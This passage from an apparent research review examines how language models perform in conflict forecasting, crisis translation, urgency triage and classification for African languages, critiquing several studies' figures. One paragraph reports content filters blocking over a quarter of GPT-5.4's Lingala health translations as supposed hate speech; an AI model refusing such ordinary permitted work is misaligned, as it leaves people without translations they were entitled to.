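Llama's predictions were almost the same for the two African groups. It also predicted escalation for every month in Ukraine, Haiti, Palestine and Israel, although Israel has the highest attention ratio. GPT-4o predicted escalation for every month in Mali and none in Ethiopia, though both are in the middle group. If scarce coverage caused these constant predictions of escalation, they should have occurred mostly in countries with little coverage.

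A simpler explanation for Llama's answers is that it associates some countries with war, however much news coverage they receive. This doesn't fit every case, since Llama flagged no months in Lebanon, where violence escalated in eight. Nemkova acknowledges having no access to either model's training data, so the link to coverage is an inference from a correlation.

The kind of error differed by region. In the nine African countries, Llama raised 192 false alarms and missed two escalations. In Colombia and Lebanon, it raised no false alarms and missed all 14 escalations.

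### Could the models have forecast anything?

With only a country's name and dates, the models had almost nothing to distinguish one month from another. Llama 3.3's knowledge ends in December 2023, according to *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026), so about 26 of the 30 test months fall after it. A forecaster with no information about individual months has no reason to vary its answer from month to month. Always answering "yes" earns a higher F1 than always answering "no", which scores zero. Llama's behaviour in this condition is therefore not evidence that it would ignore useful information if it had any.

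GPT-4o's results for Nigeria are the best sign of forecasting skill. Conflict escalated in three of the four months it flagged there, but four predictions are too few to rule out luck.

The condition with event counts is a better test because the counts change from month to month. With these counts, Llama predicted escalation in far fewer months in the nine African countries, but only 26 of its 92 predictions (28%) were correct. Violence escalated in the same share of all 270 cases, so choosing months at random would have done about as well. This supports Nemkova's view that the models made poor use of the numbers.

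However, the numbers given to the models were much less useful than those given to the regression. The models got three event counts, all from before the 30 days that the regression's inputs covered. They got no death tolls, although the question was about deaths. The regression had the deaths in those 30 days, including the two-week level used as the baseline for the outcome. Nemkova says that models might do better with death tolls or a different presentation, but still concludes that the problem is how they interpret evidence. Giving the models the same eleven numbers as the regression would test that conclusion directly.

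The fall in F1 also overstates the harm from adding event counts. With the counts, Llama's precision in the countries with little coverage rose from 0.252 to 0.300, slightly above the regression's 0.291. Its F1 fell because it predicted escalation only 70 times instead of 210 and caught 21 escalations instead of 53. In another version of the study, *Invisible Conflicts*, Llama with event counts scored 0.329 in these countries, much closer to the 0.344 scored by always predicting escalation.

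Nemkova uses the regression to argue that escalation was predictable from recent data. The evidence for this is good in the middle group, where the regression flagged 117 cases, 39 of which escalated, compared with about 26 expected from a random selection of the same size. In the countries with little coverage, it also flagged 117 cases, but 34 escalated, compared with about 30 expected at random. That difference could easily be due to chance. Escalation in those countries may be hard to forecast from these numbers by any method.

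### Tests with more evidence

In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave the same two models much more information. Each prompt included 60 days of conflict statistics, economic and social indicators, and forecasts from two statistical models. The language models forecast 14 days ahead for 310 cases, split equally among Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Violence escalated in 65 cases, so always predicting escalation would give an F1 score of 0.347.

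Llama scored 0.278 when it answered once. GPT-4o scored 0.028, because it predicted no escalation in almost every case and identified only one of the 65 escalations. Nemkova and Indukuri then had the models review their first answer, name the main source of uncertainty and follow an instruction for that type of uncertainty. For example, if sources conflicted, the model had to compare them one by one. This raised Llama's score to 0.379 and GPT-4o's to 0.328. Llama's true score could plausibly lie between 0.322 and 0.436, so even its best result is not clearly better than predicting escalation every time.

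The review raised Llama's F1 from 0.233 to 0.373 in Sudan and from 0.427 to 0.475 in Somalia, but only from 0.148 to 0.167 in Ethiopia. Somalia's scores are high partly because 18 of its 62 cases were escalations, and always predicting escalation there would score 0.450. Nemkova and Indukuri give no score for the statistical forecasts alone, so it is unclear whether the language models improved on the forecasts in the prompt or made them worse.

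These results also suggest that models do not assign each country a fixed category. Llama predicted escalation in every month in Myanmar when given only a name and dates, but missed all of Myanmar's escalations when given 60 days of evidence. GPT-4o went from flagging every month in Sudan to flagging almost nothing in any of the five countries. The tasks differ somewhat, but the answer clearly depends on the prompt as well as the country. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) likewise found that forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and the framing of the prompt.

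### An earlier study in which evidence helped

Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, reported that extra evidence improved forecasts. They asked GPT-4 and the older Llama 2 to label the coming month as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and to estimate the number of deaths. The study covered about 59 months in each of five countries. In one condition, the models used only what they had learned in training. In the other, they also received a summary of news from the previous three months, two measures of the tone of events and coverage, and weekly death tolls for the past 12 weeks.

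The table shows GPT-4's results. The error is the average difference between the predicted and recorded number of deaths.

| Country | Macro F1: training only | With evidence | Error in deaths: training only | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 0.214 | 0.333 | 513 | 518 |
| Ethiopia | 0.209 | 0.209 | 447 | 447 |
| Somalia | 0.117 | 0.096 | 326 | 363 |
| Israel | 0.147 | 0.271 | 218 | 94 |
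| Iran | 0.165 | 0.198 | 176 | 97 |

The evidence helped clearly in Israel, somewhat in Iran and only partly in Sudan, and it made both results worse in Somalia. Nemkova and colleagues suggest that the retrieved news for Somalia may have been sparse or of poor quality, but they did not test this.

For Sudan, GPT-4's precision and recall without evidence are exactly what a model would get by choosing the same label every month, which was the right label in 44 of 59 months. With evidence, GPT-4 was right in 43 months. Its macro F1 rose because it correctly identified some months with rarer labels, although it also mislabelled some months with the common one. This is a modest sign of forecasting, since GPT-4's answers now varied with the evidence and some of the changed answers were correct.

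The Ethiopian figures should be set aside. Every published GPT-4 score for Ethiopia is identical in the two conditions, to the last decimal place, which is very unlikely unless someone copied the results from one to the other. The study's text reports an improvement in Ethiopia from 0.209 to 0.271, but in its results 0.271 is the score for Israel. Llama 2's label scores for Israel without evidence are also identical to GPT-4's label scores for Israel with evidence.

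The two studies appear to disagree about whether evidence helps, partly because they used different metrics. A model that predicts escalation every month does well on F1 for escalation but badly on macro F1, because it scores zero for every other label. Varying its answers therefore tends to lower the first score and raise the second. The evidence also differed, since the 2025 study supplied recent death tolls and news.

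### Forecasts by newer models

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and newer systems that can search the web are much better forecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. ForecastBench is a benchmark of questions about future events, some drawn from ACLED. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

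In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that searched the web before answering. The system beat a baseline without a language model on ForecastBench as a whole, but that is little evidence of how well it forecasts conflict. Every method did well on the 40 ACLED conflict questions, because only about five of the 40 events happened, and forecasters can score well on such questions by giving every event a low probability.

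Tiwari and colleagues tested whether combining language models with an organisation's existing statistical forecasts made the forecasts more accurate. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. On 72 ACLED questions, adding four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, reduced the score from 0.155 to 0.149, but this improvement could be due to chance. Over all 4,974 questions in the study, the combination reduced the score by a more reliable 3.35%, even though the best language model alone did about 25% worse than the existing forecasts.

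When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast before asking for theirs, the models' forecasts moved towards it and added only about half as much as when the models hadn't seen it. An agency that wants a second opinion should get the model's forecast before showing it the existing one.

Some humanitarian organisations could make this comparison now. VIEWS, a machine-learning system from the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, publishes monthly conflict forecasts up to three years ahead. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* lists Sudan and Nigeria among the places where VIEWS expected the most battle deaths that year. To justify the cost of a language model, an agency would need to show that the model improves on such forecasts in the countries where the agency works. It cannot learn this from the ForecastBench results, which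 group conflict questions by source, not by country.

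## Experiments that give the same crisis message in different languages

The conflict experiments kept the text in English and changed the country. To measure a language gap, researchers instead translate one message into several languages and compare a model's answers. The answers can differ because of the language or because of a faulty translation.

In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked ChatGPT in different languages how many people particular airstrikes had killed. ChatGPT gave lower figures in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. The study covered only Hebrew, Arabic, Turkish and Kurdish, so it provides no evidence about sub-Saharan languages.

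Translation errors can account for most of a measured gap between languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored 97.6% in English and 94.4% in Swahili on a multilingual mathematics test. With corrected test data, it scored 99.6% and 99.2%, so the gap fell from 3.2 points to 0.4. Crisis studies that rely on machine translation have the same weakness, and they usually have no corrected version for comparison.

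### Health texts and open-weight systems

Ticona and Anastasopoulos first tested translation itself, using TICO-19. Of the 2,100 test sentences in TICO-19, 1,153 come from Wikipedia, 676 from medical papers and only 104 from medical conversations, according to *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). TICO-19 scores therefore mostly reflect formal health writing, not the way a patient describes symptoms.

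The study covered 30 languages, ten of them African, and four open-weight systems. Meta's NLLB-200 and the newer X-ALMA are built for translation. The two general models are Cohere's Aya-101, trained on 101 languages, and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which officially supports eight languages, none of them African. The table shows their spBLEU scores, with Spanish for comparison.

| Language | Aya-101: from English | Into English | Llama 3.2 1B: from English | Into English |
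|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.6 | 38.5 | 2.9 | 15.7 |
| Hausa | 20.4 | 30.6 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Amharic | 13.2 | 28.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 10.2 | 24.7 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Somali | 9.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Luganda (Ganda) | 7.2 | 27.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Lingala | 6.2 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Tigrinya | 4.7 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Oromo | 4.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 3.7 | 13.7 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
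| Latin American Spanish | 46.8 | 48.6 | 36.8 | 42.0 |

When translating from English, Aya-101 scores above 20, the minimum for conveying even partial meaning, only for Swahili and, barely, Hausa. It scores above 20 for six of the ten African languages when translating from them into English.

The table omits NLLB and X-ALMA because their published scores probably belong to the wrong languages. NLLB has a chrF++ score of 62.1 for translation into Nigerian Fulfulde but only 22.8 for Spanish. On the same sentences, none of the commercial systems that Bansal and colleagues tested in 2026 scored above 24 for Fulfulde. X-ALMA has an spBLEU score of 55.9 in Kinyarwanda, which it does not support, but only 2.0 in Hindi, a supported language. The study's finding that NLLB was the most consistent of the four is based on these scores, so it is not a good reason for an organisation to choose NLLB.

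### Commercial systems in 2026

In May and June 2026, Bansal and colleagues ran Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) on the TICO-19 test set. They called a system usable in a language if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it passed only one threshold. The table gives the highest chrF++ score and the best verdict that any system received.

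| Language | From English | Verdict | Into English | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 65.6 | usable | 52.2 | usable |
| Swahili | 61.6 | usable | 68.1 | usable |
| Arabic | 59.3 | usable | 69.2 | usable |
| Zulu | 53.6 | borderline | 68.4 | usable |
| Hausa | 53.4 | borderline | 60.2 | usable |
| Kinyarwanda | 49.1 | borderline | 52.9 | borderline |
| Luganda | 48.3 | borderline | 55.5 | usable |
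| Somali | 46.6 | borderline | 59.4 | usable |
| Oromo | 43.6 | unusable | 55.5 | usable |
| Amharic | 35.8 | unusable | 61.1 | usable |
| Kanuri | 29.9 | unusable | 46.3 | borderline |
| Tigrinya (Ethiopia) | 25.4 | unusable | 56.8 | usable |
| Dinka | 25.3 | unusable | 33.6 | unusable |
| Tigrinya (Eritrea) | 24.9 | unusable | 52.6 | borderline |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 24.0 | unusable | 47.3 | borderline |

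Translation into English is usable for ten of the 15 languages, but translation from English is usable for only three. One of the three, Lingala, would be borderline without Microsoft's system, which scores almost 20 points higher from English than the next system. Lingala is also the only language in the table with a higher score from English than into it. This pattern would be expected if Microsoft's training data included the Lingala translations in TICO-19, which has been public since 2020, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

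Google Translate scored highest in most of the African languages. Language models did best in a few. For example, GPT-5.4 scored highest for translating Ethiopian Tigrinya into English. The test probably understates what language models can do, because the team switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning and used small, cheap versions of Gemini and Claude.

Language models did better in another health test. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) used World Health Organization course materials that had been behind a login page, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. Somali was the only sub-Saharan language in the main comparison. For translation into Somali, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.1 on chrF++ and the largest NLLB model scored 48.2.

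The two results conflict less than they seem to. NLLB, released in 2022, is a weaker baseline than today's Google Translate. Merx and colleagues also had Gemini translate whole documents, which raised its Somali score from 52.2 to 55.0, while Bansal's team gave every system one sentence at a time. An agency that translates a leaflet with a language model should therefore give it the whole text at once.

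### Why it is easier to collect information than to give instructions

As in the general benchmarks, models are better at understanding African languages than at writing them. For Amharic, the best chrF++ scores are 61.1 for translation into English and 35.8 for translation from English.

Errors are more common and harder to catch in translations out of English, the direction used to send instructions. An English-speaking responder who reads "my child has a frog" can see that something is wrong and ask again. But when the same office sends out a notice in Amharic, there may be nobody there who can read it, and the people who can read it have no English original to check. One faulty notice can mislead thousands of people.

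Ticona and Anastasopoulos write that understanding affected communities is harder than providing them with information. Their scores suggest the opposite, since their systems translated into English better than out of it.

Some of the difference between translating from English and into English comes from how translations are scored. Arabic has plenty of digital text, but its best score is 10 points lower from English than into English, probably because Arabic words take many forms and a correct translation can use different forms from the reference for most words. Amharic and Tigrinya have a further disadvantage because each character of their script stands for a whole syllable, so one wrong vowel makes the whole character wrong.

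Amharic does, however, score higher than Swahili and Hausa on COMET, which uses a neural network to compare the meaning of translations. The best scores for translation from English are 0.870 for Amharic, 0.845 for Swahili and 0.811 for Hausa. Bansal and colleagues distrust COMET for lower-resource languages and medical text, so these scores do not prove that the Amharic is good, but they do mean that people who read Amharic need to check the "unusable" verdict.

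Scores for translation into English may also overstate how well models translate real messages. The Swahili and Hausa sentences in TICO-19 are careful translations of English originals. Real messages contain misspellings, dialect and mixed languages, which probably make them harder to translate.

### Errors that a good score can hide

Four people compared samples of the English output from Microsoft and Gemini with the English originals and rated each sentence from 1 (incomprehensible or dangerously misleading) to 5 (fluent and complete). Bansal and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more as usable. For Lingala, 76% of Microsoft's sentences and 81% of Gemini's were usable. Each system also had critical errors in 12 of 168 sentences, or 7%. At that rate, a ten-sentence message would have about a one in two chance of containing at least one critical error.

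The raters' results match the score-based verdicts only loosely. Gemini's translations from Eritrean Tigrinya score as borderline, but raters found 85% of the sentences usable, a higher share than for Microsoft's Lingala translations, which score as usable. The ratings suggest lowering the BLEU threshold for "usable" from 30 to about 23.5, which would make translation into English usable for every African language in the table except Dinka. That estimate comes from seven sets of output in four languages, so the threshold remains uncertain.

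Many of the errors are in fluent English, which makes them hard to notice. Gemini turned a Lingala sentence about women who were not eligible for a treatment into one about women who were not permitted to enter. It translated a Kanuri sentence about Turkey seizing ventilators as one about Turkey sending them to Spain. A Dinka sentence about protective coveralls became a false statement that the World Health Organization had not approved masks against COVID-19. Gemini also repeatedly translated the Fulfulde word for "fever" as "frog", a mistake that a responder could learn to recognise.

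Sometimes a user gets no translation at all. OpenAI's content filters blocked 27% of GPT-5.4's translations from Lingala and 18% of those from Luganda, often for supposed hate speech, although the sentences were about health. Bansal's team scored blocked sentences as blanks. Excluding them raises GPT-5.4's chrF++ score for Luganda from 48.0 to 56.8, so the filter accounts for much of the low score. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences, usually with an explanation that it did not know the language well enough, which is inconvenient for users but safer than an invented message.

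Quality can also change without warning. Google's score for translating Somali into English was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. An agency that tested the service in 2023 and relied on that result in 2025 would have been using a far worse translator than the one it had tested.

### Rating the urgency of the same scenario

In their second experiment, Ticona and Anastasopoulos had Llama 3.2 1B rate 100 crisis scenarios on a six-level scale from "not urgent" to "critical". They drafted the scenarios with ChatGPT, selected and edited them by hand, and used a small version of NLLB to translate them into 29 languages. The model received the instruction and the scenario in the same language. The table shows its ratings for the four scenarios where they varied most across languages, so these are extreme cases.

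| Language | Major gas leak | Tornado in city centre | Rivers rising rapidly | Wind, minor damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Critical | Critical | Medium | High |
| Spanish | High | Low | High | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical | Medium | Low | Low |
| Marathi | Low | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Chinese | Medium | Medium | High | Not urgent |
| Amharic | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent | No valid rating |

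Translation errors explain some of these differences. The wind scenario includes a request for help with securing loose objects and trimming trees, but the Marathi and Amharic versions omit it. The Chinese version of the gas leak scenario uses the word for "atmosphere" instead of "gas".

Other ratings must be the model's own mistakes. The Amharic version of the gas leak message still mentions the large leak, the residential area and the word "immediately", yet the model rated it "not urgent". The Marathi version is also accurate, but the model rated it "low". Llama 3.2 1B scored only 1.4 when translating Amharic into English, so it can read almost no Amharic, and "not urgent" was probably a default answer. Nobody checked all the translations, so it is unknown how much of the overall variation comes from each cause.

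The results for all 100 scenarios are no better. In 16 of the 30 languages, including English, the model failed to give a valid rating for more than a fifth of the scenarios. For the other 14, the researchers compared each English rating with the average rating in the remaining languages. The English rating barely predicted the average, which was "high" for 55% of the scenarios rated "critical" in English and 52% of those rated "medium".

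The percentages published by Ticona and Anastasopoulos imply that, in English, the model rated 31 scenarios "critical", 36 "high", 33 "medium" and none lower. Human raters reading English put 65 of the 100 at "low" or below. Ticona and Anastasopoulos describe the model as fairly reliable in English, but these figures suggest otherwise. A triage system that rates every message as at least moderately urgent does not help a responder decide which to answer first.

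The human ratings came from eight graduate students, two each for Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each rated half of the scenarios in English and the other half in their first language. None rated a scenario in an African language, and none was a professional responder.

The published percentages do not support the study's claim that these raters were consistent across languages. They imply that only 17 of the 100 scenarios received the same rating in English and in translation, when chance alone would produce about 22. Yet the number of scenarios at each level is nearly the same in both sets. For example, seven were rated "critical" in English and six in translation. Matching the ratings to the wrong scenarios during the analysis could produce this pattern. These data therefore cannot show whether people judge urgency consistently across languages, though they may well do so.

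The experiment is good evidence against using a very small model to sort emergencies in languages it was not trained on. It gives little indication of how a large commercial model would do. Translating messages into English before rating them might work better, since models translate into English better than out of it, but any translation error would carry over into the rating.

### Instructions in Lingala

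A third study used stronger models and changed only the language of the instruction. Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, asked six models whether texts mentioned human rights violations. The texts were 1,000 Telegram posts in Russian and Ukrainian about the war in Ukraine, and a set of English news reports, half of which were about attacks on human rights defenders. Professional translators put the instruction into languages including Lingala and Burmese, and native speakers checked the translations, so poor translation is less likely to have caused errors here than in the urgency test.

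The table shows each model's average F1 across the instruction languages and the standard deviation, which measures how much F1 varied between them.

| Model | Average F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.800 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.776 | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.773 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.687 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.663 | 0.055 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.564 | 0.147 |

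With instructions in Lingala and Burmese, Claude scored 0.83, Gemini 0.80 and DeepSeek 0.78. Llama and Mistral scored below 0.60 and wrongly flagged more than 80% of the texts that mentioned no violation. Half of the texts in each set mentioned a violation, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67, higher than either model.

A model can perform steadily across languages and still miss many violations. Across languages, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini missed between 28% and 35% of the violations, and GPT-4.1-mini missed about 45%. The language of the instruction also affected the steady models. For every language other than English, DeepSeek's answers differed from those it gave to the English instruction by more than chance would explain, although the effect on its F1 was small.

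Nemkova and colleagues conclude that alignment, not scale, determines stability. They use "alignment" to mean the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Their comparison cannot separate the effects of alignment and scale. They describe all six models as instruction-tuned, so the unstable ones had this training too, and Llama and Mistral are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A fair test would compare a small and a large model trained in the same way, or two models of equal size with different training.

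The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was nearly as steady as the commercial models, so the results do not support a simple choice between commercial and open-weight models either. However, DeepSeek-V3 is far too large to run on an ordinary laptop.

For an agency in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the larger limitation is that none of the texts were in Lingala. Its staff could easily write the instruction in French or English, but the reports might be in Lingala, and the study did not test that combination. *UbuntuGuard* came closer with its safety-filter test, in which even DeepSeek 3.1 did clearly worse on African-language conversations when the rules stayed in English. The tasks differ, but that result suggests that a model can follow a Lingala instruction well and still misread a Lingala report.

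## Why the errors are larger: audits of training data and training experiments

The tests described so far compare finished models, so they can show that a model does worse in Lingala than in English, but not why. To look for the cause, researchers audit the text that models learn from, or run training experiments in which they change that text and measure the effect on the model. The experiments are strong evidence that adding text in a language improves a model's performance in that language. None of them tested whether adding English text about a country would narrow a regional gap.

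### Little text

Developers use FineWeb2, a public collection of over four billion non-English web documents, to train multilingual models. Azime and colleagues report that Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents and French for about 7%, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%. The African-language share is even smaller in Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that supplies much of the text for training, partly because Common Crawl includes English. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria, puts that share at 0.057% of pages.

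The amount of available text also varies greatly among African languages. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, combined three public collections and found 5.3 billion tokens of Afrikaans and 2.9 billion of Swahili, but only 93 million of Oromo. The Oromo text comes to roughly 40 million words, so a medical term that occurs once in every million words would appear about 40 times in it, compared with a million times in a trillion words of English. A model would have far fewer examples from which to learn what the Oromo term means and how its form changes in a sentence.

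Languages with more text tend to get better results. Azime and colleagues ranked 14 African languages by the amount of text in FineWeb2 and by GPT-4o's score relative to English. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.85 for naming topics and 0.64 for translation. With so few languages, the true correlation for translation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the researchers urge caution. FineWeb2 is only a stand-in for GPT-4o's training text, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Languages with more text may also have other advantages, such as a familiar script or more attention from developers, and a correlation cannot separate these from the amount of text.

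### Language policy

Adebara and colleagues trace the shortage of text to governments' preference for English, French and Portuguese, which leaves few documents in African languages to put on the web. Ghana recognises ten of its 73 Indigenous languages for institutional use, and Kenya gives official status to 12 of 61. Schools also contribute to the shortage, because those that teach in an African language usually do so only in the first few years, alongside a foreign language, so many people never learn to write at length in the language they speak at home.

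The token counts in *AfriqueLLM* allow a rough check of this argument. Somali, an official language of Somalia, has 1.78 billion tokens, about 19 times as many as Oromo, although Oromo has more speakers. Most Oromo speakers live in Ethiopia, where Amharic was for decades the only working language of the federal government. Amharic has 989 million tokens. These figures fit the argument, but official status clearly doesn't guarantee a large amount of text. Tswana is an official language of South Africa and has no more text than Oromo, though this is probably due in part to its having far fewer speakers.

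All of this evidence is correlational. Countries with different language policies also differ in wealth, internet access and schooling, any of which could affect how much people write online. A study comparing how much text people produced before and after a government changed its language policy would be more convincing.

### Mislabelled and poor text

Some text in African languages never reaches a model because of how it is labeled. A program labels each page in a web archive with a language, and developers use these labels to choose training text. If the program labels a Hausa page as Arabic, a developer looking for Hausa will not find it. Common Crawl's labels cover only 28 African languages, so its 0.057% share for African languages is probably an undercount.

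Data Science for Social Impact helped build CommonLID to compare tools that label text by language. The test contains 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and dialects, with each line labelled by a speaker of its language. The largest general-purpose models scored about 24 points lower than programs made for identifying languages. The choice of tool therefore greatly affects how accurately text is labelled, but the test does not measure how many of Common Crawl's own labels are wrong.

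Labels also fail in the opposite direction, which harms rare languages most. Suppose a program wrongly labels one English page in 100,000 as Wolof. Across a billion English pages, it would produce 10,000 false Wolof pages, which could outnumber the real ones. The Pretoria lab guards against this by requiring two identification programs to agree. It kept 109,062 of 892,000 shortlisted pages, or 12%. This rule probably also rejects some genuine pages on which the programs disagree.

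The lab also tried to get more pages into the archive. In 2025, 85 contributors in 19 countries listed 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for Common Crawl. The next crawl added 343,000 African-language pages. The number of pages rose by 279% in Tswana, 259% in Sango and 160% in Luganda, although some of that growth might have happened without the campaign. The lab reports that the crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains. If those are the sites the campaign reached, only about 1.2% of their pages were labelled as being in an African language. Most of the others were presumably in English, French or Arabic, which would fit the argument about language policy.

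The lab is using all this work in AfirkaLLM, its project to build models for 40 African languages. Including existing collections, the lab gathered 26.6 million documents. It discarded about 9 million that were too short and 1 million exact duplicates, which left 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of the total, while 86 languages have under 10,000 tokens each, probably no more than a few thousand words. The first part of the lab's report, published in October 2026, covers only the data and leaves the training results for the second part. AfirkaLLM is therefore evidence that careful searching finds more text, but there are no published results yet on whether the extra text improves models.

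The subject of the training text matters as well as the amount. In many lower-resource languages, much of the available writing is religious, so a model trained on it may not learn medical terms such as "blood transfusion".

### Tokenizers that cut African words into more pieces

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from sample text, giving each frequent sequence of letters its own token. The tokenizer splits rare sequences into smaller pieces, sometimes single bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a letter of the Ge'ez script takes three, so a tokenizer with little Ge'ez in its vocabulary can need several tokens for one letter.

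Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens in the same texts in English and 19 African languages. GPT-5's tokenizer averages 1.22 tokens per word in English, 1.87 in Swahili and 8.97 in Amharic. The first sentence of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has 12 words in English ("All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights") and ten in both Swahili (*Watu wote wamezaliwa huru, hadhi na haki zao ni sawa*) and Amharic. At those averages, it would take about 15 tokens in English, 19 in Swahili and 90 in Amharic.

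The table gives the estimated number of tokens and the cost of having a model read the sentence a million times, at Somide's price of $2.50 per million tokens. The last column shows how many such sentences fit in a context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, of 128,000 tokens.

| Version | Words | Tokens | Cost of a million readings | Sentences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
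| English | 12 | 14.6 | $37 | 8,700 |
| Swahili | 10 | 18.7 | $47 | 6,800 |
| Amharic | 10 | 89.7 | $224 | 1,400 |

Swahili uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as English here, and Amharic about six times as many. The numbers depend on the words in the sentence, and the Amharic estimate is probably a little high because most of the Amharic words are short. Models generate one token at a time, so a reply in Amharic takes several times as long as the same reply in English.

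Somide gives larger ratios, 1.54 for Swahili and 7.36 for Amharic, but these compare tokens per word, which is a fair comparison only if every language needs as many words as English. The error is greatest for languages with long words. Somide's ratio for Zulu is 2.26, but the Zulu version of the sentence has only seven words, so at the average of 2.75 tokens per word it needs about 19 tokens, or 1.3 times as many as English. For the same reason, Somide's estimate of $1.35 million a year for an Amharic service, compared with $183,000 in English, is too high, though the true difference would still be large.

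The script accounts for much of the increase in tokens. Bambara needs 1.98 times as many tokens per word as English when written in Latin letters and 8.92 times as many in the N'Ko script. Users cannot change a model's tokenizer, but they can choose another model. Amharic's ratio falls from 7.36 with GPT-5's tokenizer to 2.47 with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer. The ratio for Bambara in N'Ko stays near 9 with both.

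It is less clear that extra tokens make a model less accurate. They could, because a piece of a word carries less meaning than a whole word, and the model has to learn how the pieces combine. Somide cites a 2025 experiment by Ndomba and colleagues in which tokenizers made for one language could outperform multilingual ones on African-language tasks. But recent models' scores do not follow token counts closely. In scores Anthropic published in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro did better in Amharic than in Igbo or Yoruba, even though Amharic needs four to five times as many tokens per word as either of the others if the model uses GPT-5's tokenizer.

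Azime and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains Amharic's low translation scores. They may be right, but the scoring method also gives Amharic lower scores because of its script, whatever the tokenizer. Tokenization therefore certainly makes a model more expensive to use, but only probably raises its error rate.

### Many languages in one model

A model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so training it on Hausa could make its English worse. But sharing parameters can also help, if the model can use something it learned in English when it works in Hausa.

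Yu and colleagues tested both effects by training existing open-weight models further on about 25 billion tokens, mostly text in 20 African languages. They added English, French, Portuguese and Arabic text to preserve the models' abilities in those languages. They also included Python code, mathematics and a small amount of text that GPT-4.1 had translated from English. They limited the languages with the most text to about a billion tokens each and repeated the text of those with the least several times.

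The table shows average scores before and after this training. The African scores cover the seven tasks of AfroBench-Lite in the languages used in the training. The English average probably leaves out translation, so readers cannot calculate the size of the gap between English and the African languages from the table.

| Model | African languages: before | After | English: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
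| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

All five models improved in the African languages, by 4 to 26 points. This is much better evidence than a correlation because the comparison is between the same models before and after training. Four of the five got worse in English, including Llama, which lost 7.5 points, so the languages compete to some extent.

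Yu and colleagues added 30 African languages to the training of a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, and its average score on the original 20 stayed at 58.3. If a lack of capacity were the main problem, that score should have fallen. The average on the new languages rose from 32.0 to 48.6, although the benchmark covers only five of the 30: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. Even a model with four billion parameters had enough capacity for 50 African languages at this level of performance, though capacity might become a limit at higher levels.

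Before the team added those five languages, training on the other 20 had not improved the average score in the five, which went from 32.3 to 32.0. The larger Qwen models did gain about 3 to 4 points in languages outside their training, possibly because they had trained on related ones. Still, an organisation that works in Wolof should not expect much from a model adapted to "African languages" unless its training included Wolof.

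Training in a skill carried over to other languages better than training in a language did. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on ordinary text alone, it scored 10.7 on mathematics problems in African languages. Adding code and mathematics, none of it in an African language, raised the score to 14.7. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues likewise found that mixing carefully chosen English documents with African-language text improved results.

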